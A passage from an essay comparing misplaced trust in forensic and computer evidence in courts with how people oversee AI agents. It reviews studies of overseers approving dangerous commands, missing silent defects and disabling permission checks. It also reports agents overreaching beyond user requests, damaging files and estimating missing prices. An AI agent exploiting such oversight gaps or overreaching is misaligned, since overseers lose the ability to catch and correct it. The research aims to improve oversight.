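For this reason, the convictions are poor evidence that judges and jurors thought computers infallible. The law let them assume that Horizon worked, whatever they privately believed. It is also uncertain whether the Post Office itself trusted Horizon. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a record of proceedings in the House of Lords, Lord Beamish says that the Post Office spent more than £100 million defending its position on Horizon. He accuses it of still arguing "that the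 computer cannot be wrong" by opposing an appeal over Capture, the system it used before Horizon. But an organisation may defend its computer because it trusts the system or because admitting a fault would be expensive and embarrassing. The public inquiry into the scandal found in 2025 that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors. Those who knew let other people keep a false belief about the system that they did not share.

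The presumption so far remains in place despite the scandal. In January 2025 the UK government asked for views on it in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*. Baroness Chakrabarti then proposed an amendment under which courts could admit computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment in March 2026. Lord Arbuthnot, who had supported it, expected the government to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. Those rules can change how courts test computer evidence but would leave the presumption in place. According to Parallel Parliament, he said that France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and that criminal justice in such countries had not ground to a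 halt.

Abolishing the presumption that computer evidence is correct would make it easier for defendants to question computer records. But it would not stop a party from misleading the court about the accuracy of those records, as National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct* notes.

### Belief, pressure and withheld information

People can accept a false result because they trust the machine too much or because somebody has hidden the reasons to doubt it. The judge who signed Dillon's warrant read about two apparently separate identifications and none of the evidence against them. The jurors who convicted Peter Dombrowski of armed robbery in 1985 never learned that a fingerprint report had excluded him. *European exonerations* (Schneider, Geven and Schell-Leugers, 2026) cites an analysis of the first 2,400 cases in the American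 registry of exonerations, which found that official misconduct had contributed to 54% of them. The most common kind was concealing evidence that favoured the defendant.

Sometimes the decision maker does not know that a machine was involved. In Kimberlee Williams's case, a bank investigator emailed a picture of a fraud suspect to a list of police and private investigators, and somebody on the list used face recognition to find her name. The bank investigator told police in one Maryland county about the software, but police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" Williams, according to Yu and Wessler. Officers in those two counties may have been careless, but they were not told there was a machine to trust. Warnings about the limits of face recognition would not have helped them unless somebody had also told them that the software was the source of the name.

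The records contain less evidence of pressure to close a case. The man who named Dealba as his accomplice later swore that police had pressured him to name someone, which suggests that they wanted a second suspect more than they trusted any piece of evidence. In Dillon's case, six months passed before the warrant application, so the officer does not seem to have been rushing. The delay is consistent with an officer who had little time for the case or little interest in it, and who treated a match and a confident witness as enough to finish the paperwork. The same officer might have skipped the same checks if an informant had named Dillon.

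Researchers could test whether officers trust software more than people by comparing how they follow up a face recognition match and an informant's tip of similar reliability. Kennedy's survey experiment on search warrants gives some reason to expect little difference. Police departments could supply better evidence by logging every search, what the officer learned about the result, which checks followed and whether the suspect was the right person. The log would have to include the matches that officers rejected, because those decisions are the best evidence that an officer does not think the software infallible, and they now rarely appear in public records.

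## What people catch when they supervise AI agents

A juror makes one decision after hearing two sides argue over the evidence, while someone supervising an AI agent may make a hundred small decisions in an afternoon with nobody arguing that the agent is wrong. The agent both does the work and describes it to the overseer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) add in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the overseer is usually also the user who wanted the task done, so every check delays something they are waiting for. Unlike jurors, overseers get some feedback, at least when a program crashes or the wrong item arrives.

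The research on forensic evidence and machine advice leads to four predictions about overseers.

| Prediction | Finding behind it |
|---|---|
| Admitting that an agent makes mistakes will not ensure that people check it | Many police and legal professionals voiced doubts about algorithms they had just followed |
| Errors that raise no alarm will mostly get through | Few fingerprint errors came to light, because nobody had much reason to look for them after a conviction |
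| Skill in the task will help more than familiarity with the tool | Teachers who felt confident with technology were no better at correcting an AI's wrong mark |
| A visible failure will restore scrutiny | Proven mistakes discredited the claim that fingerprint examiners never err |

All four could come true even if no overseer thinks agents infallible, so it matters why people miss errors as well as how often.

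### Dangerous commands among routine ones

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a test of how people respond to a dangerous permission prompt. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that researchers were evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

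Tiredness, habit or learning would each produce this decline, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked faster from the start. After 50 harmless prompts, a tester has some reason to expect the next one to be harmless. That expectation can justify not reading a prompt, but it can hardly justify approving a plainly dangerous command after reading it, so most of the testers who approved the command probably hadn't read it properly or hadn't understood it.

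Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, which is needed to judge how well they told dangerous commands from harmless ones. In everyday use, people refuse 3% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. If the testers refused harmless commands at the same rate, their sensitivity (d′) would be about 0.8, compared with about 1.4 for the volunteers who matched faces without a label.

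The 97% approval rate for real prompts is hard to interpret because most commands are safe. The rejection rate for plans is more revealing. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which they would not do if they thought the agent infallible. Some of these rejections must reflect a change of mind rather than an error, but users evidently do question the agent when it describes a whole approach.

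Sixty-two per cent of users had at some point turned permission checks off or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most permission prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, so they had less reason to read carefully. The company's post does not report what testers or users believed about the agent, so they could have approved its actions out of trust, fatigue or indifference.

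People did much better in a simulation with fewer and clearer decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action individually. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" as a standing rule for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. This second group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules and let 148 overreaching actions go ahead, 133 of them by approving a prompt. These figures imply that the group with rules blocked about 40% of the overreach, compared with about 60% for the group that judged each action.

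Even 40% is about three times the rate among Anthropic's testers. More than a third of the actions in Yan's simulation were overreach, so participants saw it often, and the prompts described each action for people who could not read code. The number of prompts cannot fully explain the differences in what participants missed, because the group with standing rules saw fewer prompts (10.9 on average, compared with 18) and still approved more overreach. Some participants may also have wanted the extra actions, in which case approving them was not a mistake.

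Prompts for real agents are often harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Even a user who distrusted the agent would not see the danger from such a prompt, as with the request Davidov approved.

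Before its main experiment, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 users how they handle consent prompts. Only three said they read them carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make them go away. The sample is too small for a reliable percentage, but the reason those 13 gave was inconvenience, not confidence in the agent.

### Doubt that does not lead to a catch

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) told 106 freelancers that GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", but this warning did little to help them. It was accurate, since 75% of the model's answers were right. The freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they estimated the probability of each answer, saw GPT-4's answer and revised their estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes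 researching the question online and gave a final estimate.

After researching the model's answers, Recchia and colleagues' participants were more confident in them than before, even when the answers were wrong. This suggests that they counted weak or irrelevant support as confirmation, because research should lower people's average confidence in wrong answers. Suppose research exposes 30% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who starts out 75% sure of an answer should become 81% sure if they find nothing against it, but their confidence should fall to zero if they find an error. Their average confidence in wrong answers should therefore drop to about 57%. However, the model answered only 12 questions wrongly, and the sources that people could easily find may have been misleading on some of them.

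Participants each spent roughly 16 hours on research and ended up right on about 74% of the questions, no better than if they had accepted every answer from the model. They moved less towards the model's wrong answers than towards its right ones, though. One participant, who could not settle a legal question, leaned towards the AI because "more often than not, AI is correct". That belief was true, and a person who cannot judge the law or surgery has few better grounds for a decision. These overseers knew that the model made mistakes and looked for them, but lacked the knowledge to recognise them.

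Some people notice a reason for doubt and decide not to pursue it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a participant saw an agent looking up ticket prices on an unofficial website, remarked that this defeated the point, and said "I'm just gonna trust it." For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users. One knew that accepting output unread was bad practice and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Others said they checked less when they were in a hurry or the task was unimportant.

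Professionals give similar accounts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at one technology company. The developers knew that agents make mistakes, and one estimated that an agent's explanation of its own actions was wrong about 10% of the time. Yet they rarely watched agents at work, which was partly sensible because they gave the agents small tasks and reviewed the results afterwards. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely practitioners oversaw an agent depended on how much they trusted it, but also on time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action.

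The first prediction therefore holds, since people who doubt an AI do not always check its work, and those who check do not always find the errors. Doubt may still make checking more likely. To find out, researchers would have to compare how often doubters and believers check the same work.

### Errors that raise no alarm

A silent defect is an error in an agent's work that triggers no warning and passes the checks provided. Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment in which 36 people with at least basic Python skills built six small programs with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the automatic checks, and in two it contained a silent defect. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

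Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had usable results. The table shows how far they got.

| Stage reached | Tasks with a silent defect |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 71 |
| Did something beyond the required check | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test. The largest share of missed defects came from people who checked further, but only in a general way, such as by rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. The supplied example did not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then have been zero. In five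 of the 71 tasks, people had evidence of the defect on the screen but did not realise what it meant.

In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the defect (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed it. But they were rating their finished solution, so the ratings combine their opinion of the agent with their trust in the automatic checks and in their own review. One participant explained that when the checks and test cases passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." This participant had been warned about the checks but still made a mistake much like that of a juror who treats a reported match as proof.

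Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. The extra time may have helped them catch defects, but repairing a defect also takes time. The overall catch rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, since participants fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest.

Small errors also got past people who supervised a web agent. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm, using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, participants had it work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right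 answer.

In the second study, participants judged answers the agent had already produced. When they accepted a wrong one, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. They caught 39% of wrong answers when a flowchart summarised the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The two displays came with different questions, which may account for some of the gap. The third study compared the agent's ordinary display with a new one based on that list. Accuracy was similar (73% and 77%), but people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6).

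A reasonable process is evidence that the agent chose a good method, but weak evidence that it carried out the method correctly. For example, Magentic-UI could follow a sound plan for comparing ticket prices and still invent one of the prices. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues also treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done. This may help explain why Anthropic's users scrutinise plans much more than individual commands, since someone who has just approved a plan may feel they have already checked the steps.

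People also miss problems when their attention is divided. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as false claims of scarcity. Four participants admitted looking only at the item the agent selected and overlooking manipulation elsewhere on the page. Eight said they switched between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missed actions as a result. Still, participants often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as failing to read a whole page.

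People miss many errors even when judging the output is their only task, and inattention cannot be the main problem there. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers assertions (statements about what must be true when a program runs) written by a language model. The programmers judged correct assertions with 74% accuracy and incorrect ones with 49%, and were about equally confident in both cases. If they had to call each assertion right or wrong, they rejected about half of the wrong ones and a quarter of the right ones, a sensitivity of only about 0.6. People who are this poor at telling correct output from incorrect will accept many errors even if they expect to find them.

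### Skill in the task and familiarity with the tool

More skilled programmers caught more defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. The six people who called themselves beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects they faced, the 23 intermediate programmers fixed 39%, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the beginner and advanced groups were tiny. The beginners fixed about two defects out of 12, and the advanced programmers about eight out of 14. Experience with AI agents had no detectable relationship with success, although a study of 36 people could easily miss a moderate one.

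*From Prompting to Verification* (2026), a survey of "vibe coding", in which people build software by describing what they want to an AI, similarly found that people who did more programming without AI checked AI-generated code more often. Those who had been vibe coding for longer spent less effort on repeated prompts, but the survey did not link their experience to more frequent checking. The only people who reported never checking the code before using it were non-developers. The survey measured how often people said they checked, not how many errors they found.

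Knowing more about AI may raise people's expectations of it. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment with 240 Americans. Those who scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire started each task expecting the AI to be right more often. The difference was small, about two percentage points for each point on the questionnaire, and higher expectations are not necessarily wrong. But the result is evidence against the idea that teaching people about AI will automatically make them more suspicious of it.

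Experienced people lose their advantage when an agent works with tools they don't know. One developer said they "usually will have to trust the model" about software libraries they had never used, Dhanorkar and colleagues report. Another had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They thought the code "looked legit" but admitted they were no judge of Go. Because they had reviewed every line, a record of the review would still make their oversight look diligent.

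A third developer gave the same instruction to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed. But if both agents misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way, the second appears to confirm the first one's error. Similarly, a witness may appear to confirm a mistaken face recognition match by choosing the same lookalike from a lineup.

Skill may help because skilled people know what to test or form their own view of what the answer should be. It may also make them less impressed by the agent, which would be an effect of belief. Dissanayake and colleagues did not measure how reliable participants thought the agent was, so could not separate these explanations. Less experienced participants were no less confident in their solutions, which suggests that they did not know how much they were missing.

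If catching errors takes skill, relying on agents could gradually make overseers less able to supervise them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this is already happening, citing research on skill loss among people who use automated systems. One regular user interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said that their programming skills were "getting rusty" because they generated everything with AI. Finding out how much ability overseers lose, and whether they notice, would require studies that follow the same people for years.

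### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues also used the programming experiment to test whether a visible failure makes people more careful. Each participant did two rounds of three tasks, and in one task per round the agent's code failed the checks. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after that failure, but only one of the 11 (9%) that came after an intervening task with correct code.

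The researchers suggest that a failure makes people more alert for a short time and that a single success can make them relax again. The sample is too small to establish this, since the 11 tasks came from only six people and three more catches would have raised the catch rate from 9% to 36%. The two groups also had different mixes of tasks, although the gap remained statistically significant after adjusting for task difficulty.

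The suggested explanation also fits the results less well than it seems to. Participants fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If the failure briefly improved their scrutiny and the improvement then wore off, their success rate should have returned to about 39%, not dropped to 9%. A success that follows a failure may be unusually reassuring, or much of the drop may be due to chance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, participants were about equally successful before and after a visible failure, so the fourth prediction has only weak support.

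Learning about their own mistakes may have helped participants more. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing how their three first-round solutions had performed. They were no more likely to go beyond the required check, but they recognised defects more often. One participant had begun to suspect "a trap in the questions", a suspicion about the experiment as much as the agent. Practice could also explain the improvement, because no group did a second round without seeing its results. Average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5.

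Biswas and colleagues measured how people's beliefs about an AI change as they see it succeed and fail. Their 240 participants did three tasks with what appeared to be the same AI. It was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten trials. In each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

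The researchers compared these estimates with the change that Bayes' theorem requires:

correct change in belief = (outcome − current belief) / (n + t)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, n is the number of observations the person's initial belief is worth, and t is the number of outcomes seen so far. Suppose someone thinks the AI is right 80% of the time and holds this belief as firmly as if it rested on nine earlier observations. If the AI's first answer is wrong, the correct change is (0 − 0.8) / (9 + 1) = −0.08, which lowers the estimate to 72%. Participants typically changed their estimates by about half the correct amount, which would leave them at 76% in this example.

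The perfect automation schema predicts the opposite of this slow adjustment, a sudden collapse in trust. Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. If people ended one task with an estimate 10 percentage points higher, they began the next with one about three points higher, even though the AI's accuracy differed greatly between tasks. An agent that writes excellent emails might therefore get too little scrutiny when it starts doing the accounts. Participants in this experiment learned the right answer every time, unlike overseers who miss silent defects.

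Longer experience with AI at work affects people differently. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers at two points in time. One recalled using the tools "a lot more cautiously" six months earlier, while another said that AI had increased the time needed to check whether code was correct, maintainable and secure. The first developer may have become complacent or may have correctly recognized that the tools had improved. Only a count of the errors each developer missed could show which explanation is right.

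### How much of this is belief

The experiment by Biswas and colleagues provides the most direct evidence that belief affects reliance. Participants who thought the AI was more likely to be right were more likely to let it answer, even after the researchers accounted for participants' confidence in their own ability. The researchers estimate that someone who thinks the AI is right 90% of the time has about twice the odds of delegating as someone who says 50%. An equally large increase in self-confidence roughly halves the odds. The researchers call belief the main influence, but by their estimates the two effects are similar in size.

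Participants also could not see the AI's answer before accepting it, so letting the AI answer a question is different from failing to inspect its work. The result makes it likely that overseers who expect fewer errors will check less, as the inspection rule implies they should. It does not show how many errors they miss because they expect too few.

Participants in the programming experiment left 43 defects unresolved. In six of these cases, they did nothing beyond the required check, which could reflect either excessive trust or a lack of effort. In another 14, they tested a specific risk but chose the wrong one, misread the evidence or failed to repair the defect. These participants were actively looking for errors, so blind faith in the agent is a poor explanation, and about a third of the failures seem to be mainly a matter of skill. In the remaining 23 cases, participants made only a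 general check. They may have thought that the code was probably fine, wanted to finish, or not known what else to test. One participant told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks "felt low stakes", which points to a lack of effort, but the experiment cannot show how many of these 23 cases were due to excessive trust, lack of effort or lack of skill.

Skill matters less in catching Anthropic's planted commands, which were meant to be obviously dangerous. The low catch rate and the decline over a session fit fatigue or habit best, and unreadable prompts add to the problem in everyday use. Belief probably contributes, but not necessarily belief in infallibility, since people can also stop reading because they correctly believe that dangerous commands are rare. None of these studies found that overseers commonly think agents never err, and the plans they rejected and the doubts they voiced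 suggest that most don't think so.

An experiment could separate the causes of missed errors. Researchers would first test each overseer's skill, then run a practice session in which some overseers see many errors and others almost none. This should change how many errors they expect without changing their later workload. The overseers would then supervise an agent through several hundred outputs, with errors planted at random points. The researchers would separately vary the number of prompts and the payment for catching an error, and record whether each person opened the evidence, which errors they caught and which sound outputs they rejected. Afterwards, each person would review the errors they had missed, mixed with sound outputs, with a warning and no time limit. If they still missed an error, that would suggest a lack of skill. Belief, fatigue or incentives would be more likely explanations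 for the errors they now caught.

The researchers would also have to ask participants how many of the next 1,000 outputs they expected to be wrong. If participants caught fewer errors as a session went on but their estimate stayed the same, fatigue would be the better explanation. Belief would be the better explanation if the two practice groups had the same workload and payment, and the group that caught fewer errors also expected fewer. Because the question itself could make people more alert, the researchers should ask only half the participants and compare their catch rate with that of the rest.

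## Trials of ways to correct misplaced trust

Judges, forensic laboratories and software companies have tried to stop people from trusting technical results too much. They have tried telling people how often such results are wrong, changing when people see a result, and changing what people stand to lose by accepting it. Any of these remedies can do harm even if it makes people reject more wrong answers, because people may also reject more right ones.

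Suppose an overseer reviews 100 outputs, ten of them wrong, and rejects four of the wrong ones and five of the correct ones. After a warning, the overseer rejects six wrong outputs and 20 correct ones. The share of errors caught has risen from 40% to 60%, but sensitivity (d′) has fallen from about 1.3 to 1.0, so the overseer is now worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. The warning may still be worthwhile. If a missed error costs 5,000 dollars and rejecting a correct output costs 100, catching two more errors saves 10,000 dollars, while rejecting 15 more correct outputs costs 1,500. If errors cost less or the machine were more reliable, the warning could easily cost more than it saves.

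Only an experiment that includes both correct and incorrect results can show whether people have become better at telling them apart or merely more suspicious. Most courtroom experiments don't meet this standard because they present one incriminating match, never establish whether it is correct, and count the guilty verdicts.

### Telling jurors how often a test is wrong

The most direct way to correct a false belief about an error rate is to state the true rate. In *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020) had 897 people read about a convenience store robbery in which the only evidence linking the defendant to the crime was a fingerprint or voice comparison. The expert either declared a match or gave a likelihood ratio, and only some participants received jury instructions that included an error rate.

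The error rate reduced guilty verdicts only when the expert had declared a fingerprint match. It made no difference when the fingerprint expert gave a likelihood ratio, or when the evidence was a voice comparison. The inflated belief explanation predicts this pattern, since learning the error rate should lower trust only among people who expected fewer errors. Participants already doubted voice comparison, and the odds of a guilty verdict were about seven times higher with fingerprints. A likelihood ratio may also have made the fingerprint evidence seem less than certain before the instructions mentioned error. But the eight groups averaged about 112 people each, so the experiment could have missed modest effects in some of them.

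Other researchers have found no effect or the opposite effect. In *Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence*, Nance and Morris (2005) tested members of an Illinois jury pool and expected that a fairly high laboratory error rate would make them more cautious. Where the error rate had any discernible effect, it made them more willing to convict.

In a master's thesis, *The Impact of Narrative Consistency on Jurors' Utilization of DNA Evidence*, Reiser (2015) found that mock jurors did not respond to being told how often a laboratory falsely declared DNA matches. The analysis covered 204 people who read about a theft from an office safe. All learned that the defendant's DNA matched the only DNA on the safe, and that the chance of a coincidental match was about 1 in 100 million. Half also learned that the laboratory falsely declared a match in about 1 in 100 tests. For anyone who had assumed that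 the laboratory never erred, this should have reduced the value of the match as evidence by a factor of about a million.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because how jurors should respond to an error rate depends on what they assumed beforehand. The table uses Reiser's figures to show how hearing an error rate of "1 in 100" should change the likelihood ratio for jurors who had assumed different false positive probabilities (FPPs).

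| FPP the juror had assumed | Likelihood ratio before hearing the rate | Likelihood ratio afterwards | Willingness to convict should |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | About 9 million | About 100 | Fall |
| 1 in 100 | About 100 | About 100 | Stay the same |
| 1 in 10 | About 10 | About 100 | Rise |

The top row corresponds to the median answer for DNA in Koehler's survey, and the bottom row to the average in the survey by Ribeiro and colleagues. If a jury pool contains both kinds of people, a stated error rate could improve everyone's judgement and leave the conviction rate unchanged. The jurors tested by Nance and Morris generally gave the match too little weight, so an increase in convictions may have corrected their judgement. Thompson and colleagues largely avoided this problem by varying the stated rate, and their participants convicted less often when the rate was higher.

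A juror who ignores the error rate may still reach the right verdict if the other evidence is strong. When the other evidence was weak, Reiser's participants seem to have been cautious for reasons other than the error rate. In an earlier experiment for the thesis, everyone who read about a match also learned the error rate. When the defendant had a good alibi and the eyewitness was unsure, these participants put the chance of guilt below 50% on average despite the match.

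Researchers could test the remedy better by asking jurors to estimate the error rate before telling them the actual rate. If the remedy works, jurors who guessed too low should become less willing to convict, and those who guessed too high should become more willing.

### Cautious wording and cross-examination

Judges and the US Department of Justice have pressed firearms examiners to describe their conclusions more modestly. Garrett, Scurich and Crozier (2020), in *Mock Jurors’ Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony*, tested whether such wording affects verdicts. In their first experiment, 1,420 people read a case in which an examiner gave one of seven conclusions. Compared with an inconclusive result, a declared match tripled the rate of guilty verdicts, whether the examiner called it a simple identification or claimed only "a reasonable degree of ballistic certainty". The only wording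 that weakened this effect was that the defendant's gun "cannot be excluded", which doubled the rate.

More recent research has found the same insensitivity. Stetson University (2025) quotes a July 2025 ruling from Cook County, Illinois, that describes an experiment with mock jurors. Verdicts did not differ between jurors who heard that marks on a bullet were "consistent with" the defendant's gun and jurors who heard the examiner identify the gun outright.

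Jurors may reasonably think that an examiner who is certain to "a reasonable degree" is simply certain. None of these phrases includes how often examiners are wrong, so jurors have little basis for judging the match. "Cannot be excluded", by contrast, suggests that other guns could also have fired the bullet. According to CSAFE, the researchers saw it as a consolation that examiners can avoid overstating their conclusions without losing credibility. But because the examiner remains credible, cautious wording does little to protect a defendant when the match is wrong.

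Cross-examination lets a lawyer explain what the cautious wording leaves out, but it had no consistent effect on verdicts in the second firearms experiment, which had 1,260 participants. In *Juror Certainty about Firearm Evidence* (2025), Shooter, Scanlon and Cooper found that cross-examination about criticisms of firearms evidence made jurors less certain. Their certainty did not return when the expert responded that courts routinely admit such evidence. The two results are compatible because jurors can become less certain and still convict.

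In *How Cross-Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors’ Evaluations of Forensic Science* (2019), jurors were less likely to convict when a bite-mark expert admitted under cross-examination that he had relied on subjective judgement, or that he had seen information about the case that was irrelevant to the comparison and could have biased him. Experts could protect themselves from the criticism about bias by following procedures that hid such information from them.

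Distinguishing between experts this way is sensible if hiding the information makes their conclusions more accurate. But bite-mark analysis has high false positive rates, and shielding an examiner from bias does not make the method sound, so a jury could trust a carefully conducted comparison that is still mostly guesswork.

### Opposing experts

A defence expert can do more than a cross-examining lawyer by offering a rival conclusion. Mitchell and Garrett (2021), in *Battling to a draw*, tested three kinds of rebuttal to a prosecution fingerprint expert on 1,716 adults. One defence expert explained the general risk of error in comparing fingerprints, a second said the crime-scene print was unsuitable for comparison, and a third said it did not come from the defendant. All three changed how people saw the prosecution's evidence, but the two who had examined the print were more effective than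 the one who described the general risk.

The results were similar for firearms evidence. In *The Impact of Defense Experts on Juror Perceptions of Firearms Examination Testimony* (Garrett, Gutierrez and Scurich, 2024), most participants convicted when the examiner's testimony went unchallenged, but calling a defence expert significantly reduced guilty verdicts. The defence expert also lowered participants' opinion of firearms examination in general. Evidently, people will revise their view of these methods when someone credible disagrees, rather than hold a fixed belief that the methods are infallible.

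Assuming that two disagreeing experts cancel each other out can still be a mistake. In the fingerprint experiment described earlier, examiners falsely declared a match for 0.68% of pairs from different people and missed 7.88% of true matches. If two examiners with these error rates work independently, one may report a match while the other excludes the defendant. Leaving inconclusive results aside, the match has a likelihood ratio of about 135 and the exclusion has one of about 0.08. Multiplying them gives about 11, so the two reports together still favour the prosecution, because examiners miss true matches much more often than they declare false ones.

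This assumes that nobody selected the experts for their opinions. If the defence consulted five examiners and called the only one who disagreed with the prosecution, the disagreement would be much weaker evidence. An overseer who asks one AI system after another until one objects has the same problem. A second opinion helps people tell correct answers from incorrect ones only to the extent that its errors differ from the first opinion's, and the person weighing it needs to know how it came about.

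### Evidence about the examiner and training for jurors

A court can also tell jurors how well the particular examiner performs. Laboratories can measure this with blind proficiency tests, in which they slip samples with known answers into an examiner's ordinary work. Crozier, Kukucka and Garrett (2020), in *Juror appraisals of forensic evidence*, had 1,398 people read about a trial that depended on a bite mark or a fingerprint. Some learned that the examiner had made no mistakes in blind tests over the past year, some learned of six mistakes, and others heard nothing about test results.

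Participants convicted less often when the examiner had made six mistakes, so they used the information to tell a worse examiner from a better one. But they convicted no more often when told of a perfect record than when told nothing about the examiner's record. They may have assumed an excellent record until they heard otherwise, which would fit a belief in near-infallibility. In a second study with 1,420 people, a perfect record did help, and it protected the examiner under cross-examination, which mainly hurt the examiner with six mistakes.

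Even so, 65% of participants in Crozier and colleagues' first study and 71% in their second voted to convict on that examiner's evidence. Whether they should have been more cautious depends on how many tests the six mistakes came from. Six false matches in 20 tests would make the examiner almost useless, while six in 2,000 would be better than the fingerprint examiners' average. Participants also changed their opinion of the examiner but not of bite-mark comparison, which deserved the criticism more. If laboratories could choose which scores to disclose, they would have an incentive to reveal only the good ones.

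Training jurors to recognise weak testimony has produced some of the clearest evidence that people can learn to trust more selectively. In *Improving Juror Assessments of Forensic Testimony and Its Effects on Decision-Making*, 641 adults watched a mock trial, and some also watched an informational video about forensic science. Those who did not see the video rated an expert who gave low-quality fingerprint testimony as highly as one who gave high-quality testimony, while those who saw it rated the low-quality expert and testimony lower. FIU News' *Juries that don't understand forensic science can send innocent people to prison* adds that the video did not make people distrust fingerprint evidence in general.

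However, the video had no effect on verdicts or on how participants rated the print itself. They may have thought that a poor witness could still have the right answer. Special jury instructions had no effect on anything the researchers measured. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Enhancing fairness in DNA jury trials* cites interviews after six real trials in New South Wales, in which jurors who admitted having trouble with the DNA evidence had convicted anyway. They may not have needed to understand the DNA evidence if the other evidence was strong.

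### Warnings to people who use AI

Studies of AI warnings, unlike most jury experiments, usually use tasks with known answers. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people with no medical training pretended to diagnose an invented disease by deciding whether pictures of tissue had more dark or light cells. An AI's recommendation appeared above each picture.

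In the first experiment, 175 students classified 60 pictures with the AI's help. Before starting, some read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. The AI was right about 50 of the pictures and wrong about the ten with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. The students then classified 25 more pictures alone, to test whether they had learned the AI's mistake.

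Students who read nothing about the AI's accuracy followed its wrong advice more as the task went on, while those who read "20% wrong" or "80% correct" stayed about as cautious as at the start. In the second half of the assisted task, the "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer errors on the misleading pictures than the group that read nothing. But the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives little support to the paper's advice to emphasise errors over accuracy. The groups also did not differ significantly once the AI was removed, so there is only weak evidence that the warning stopped students from learning the AI's bias.

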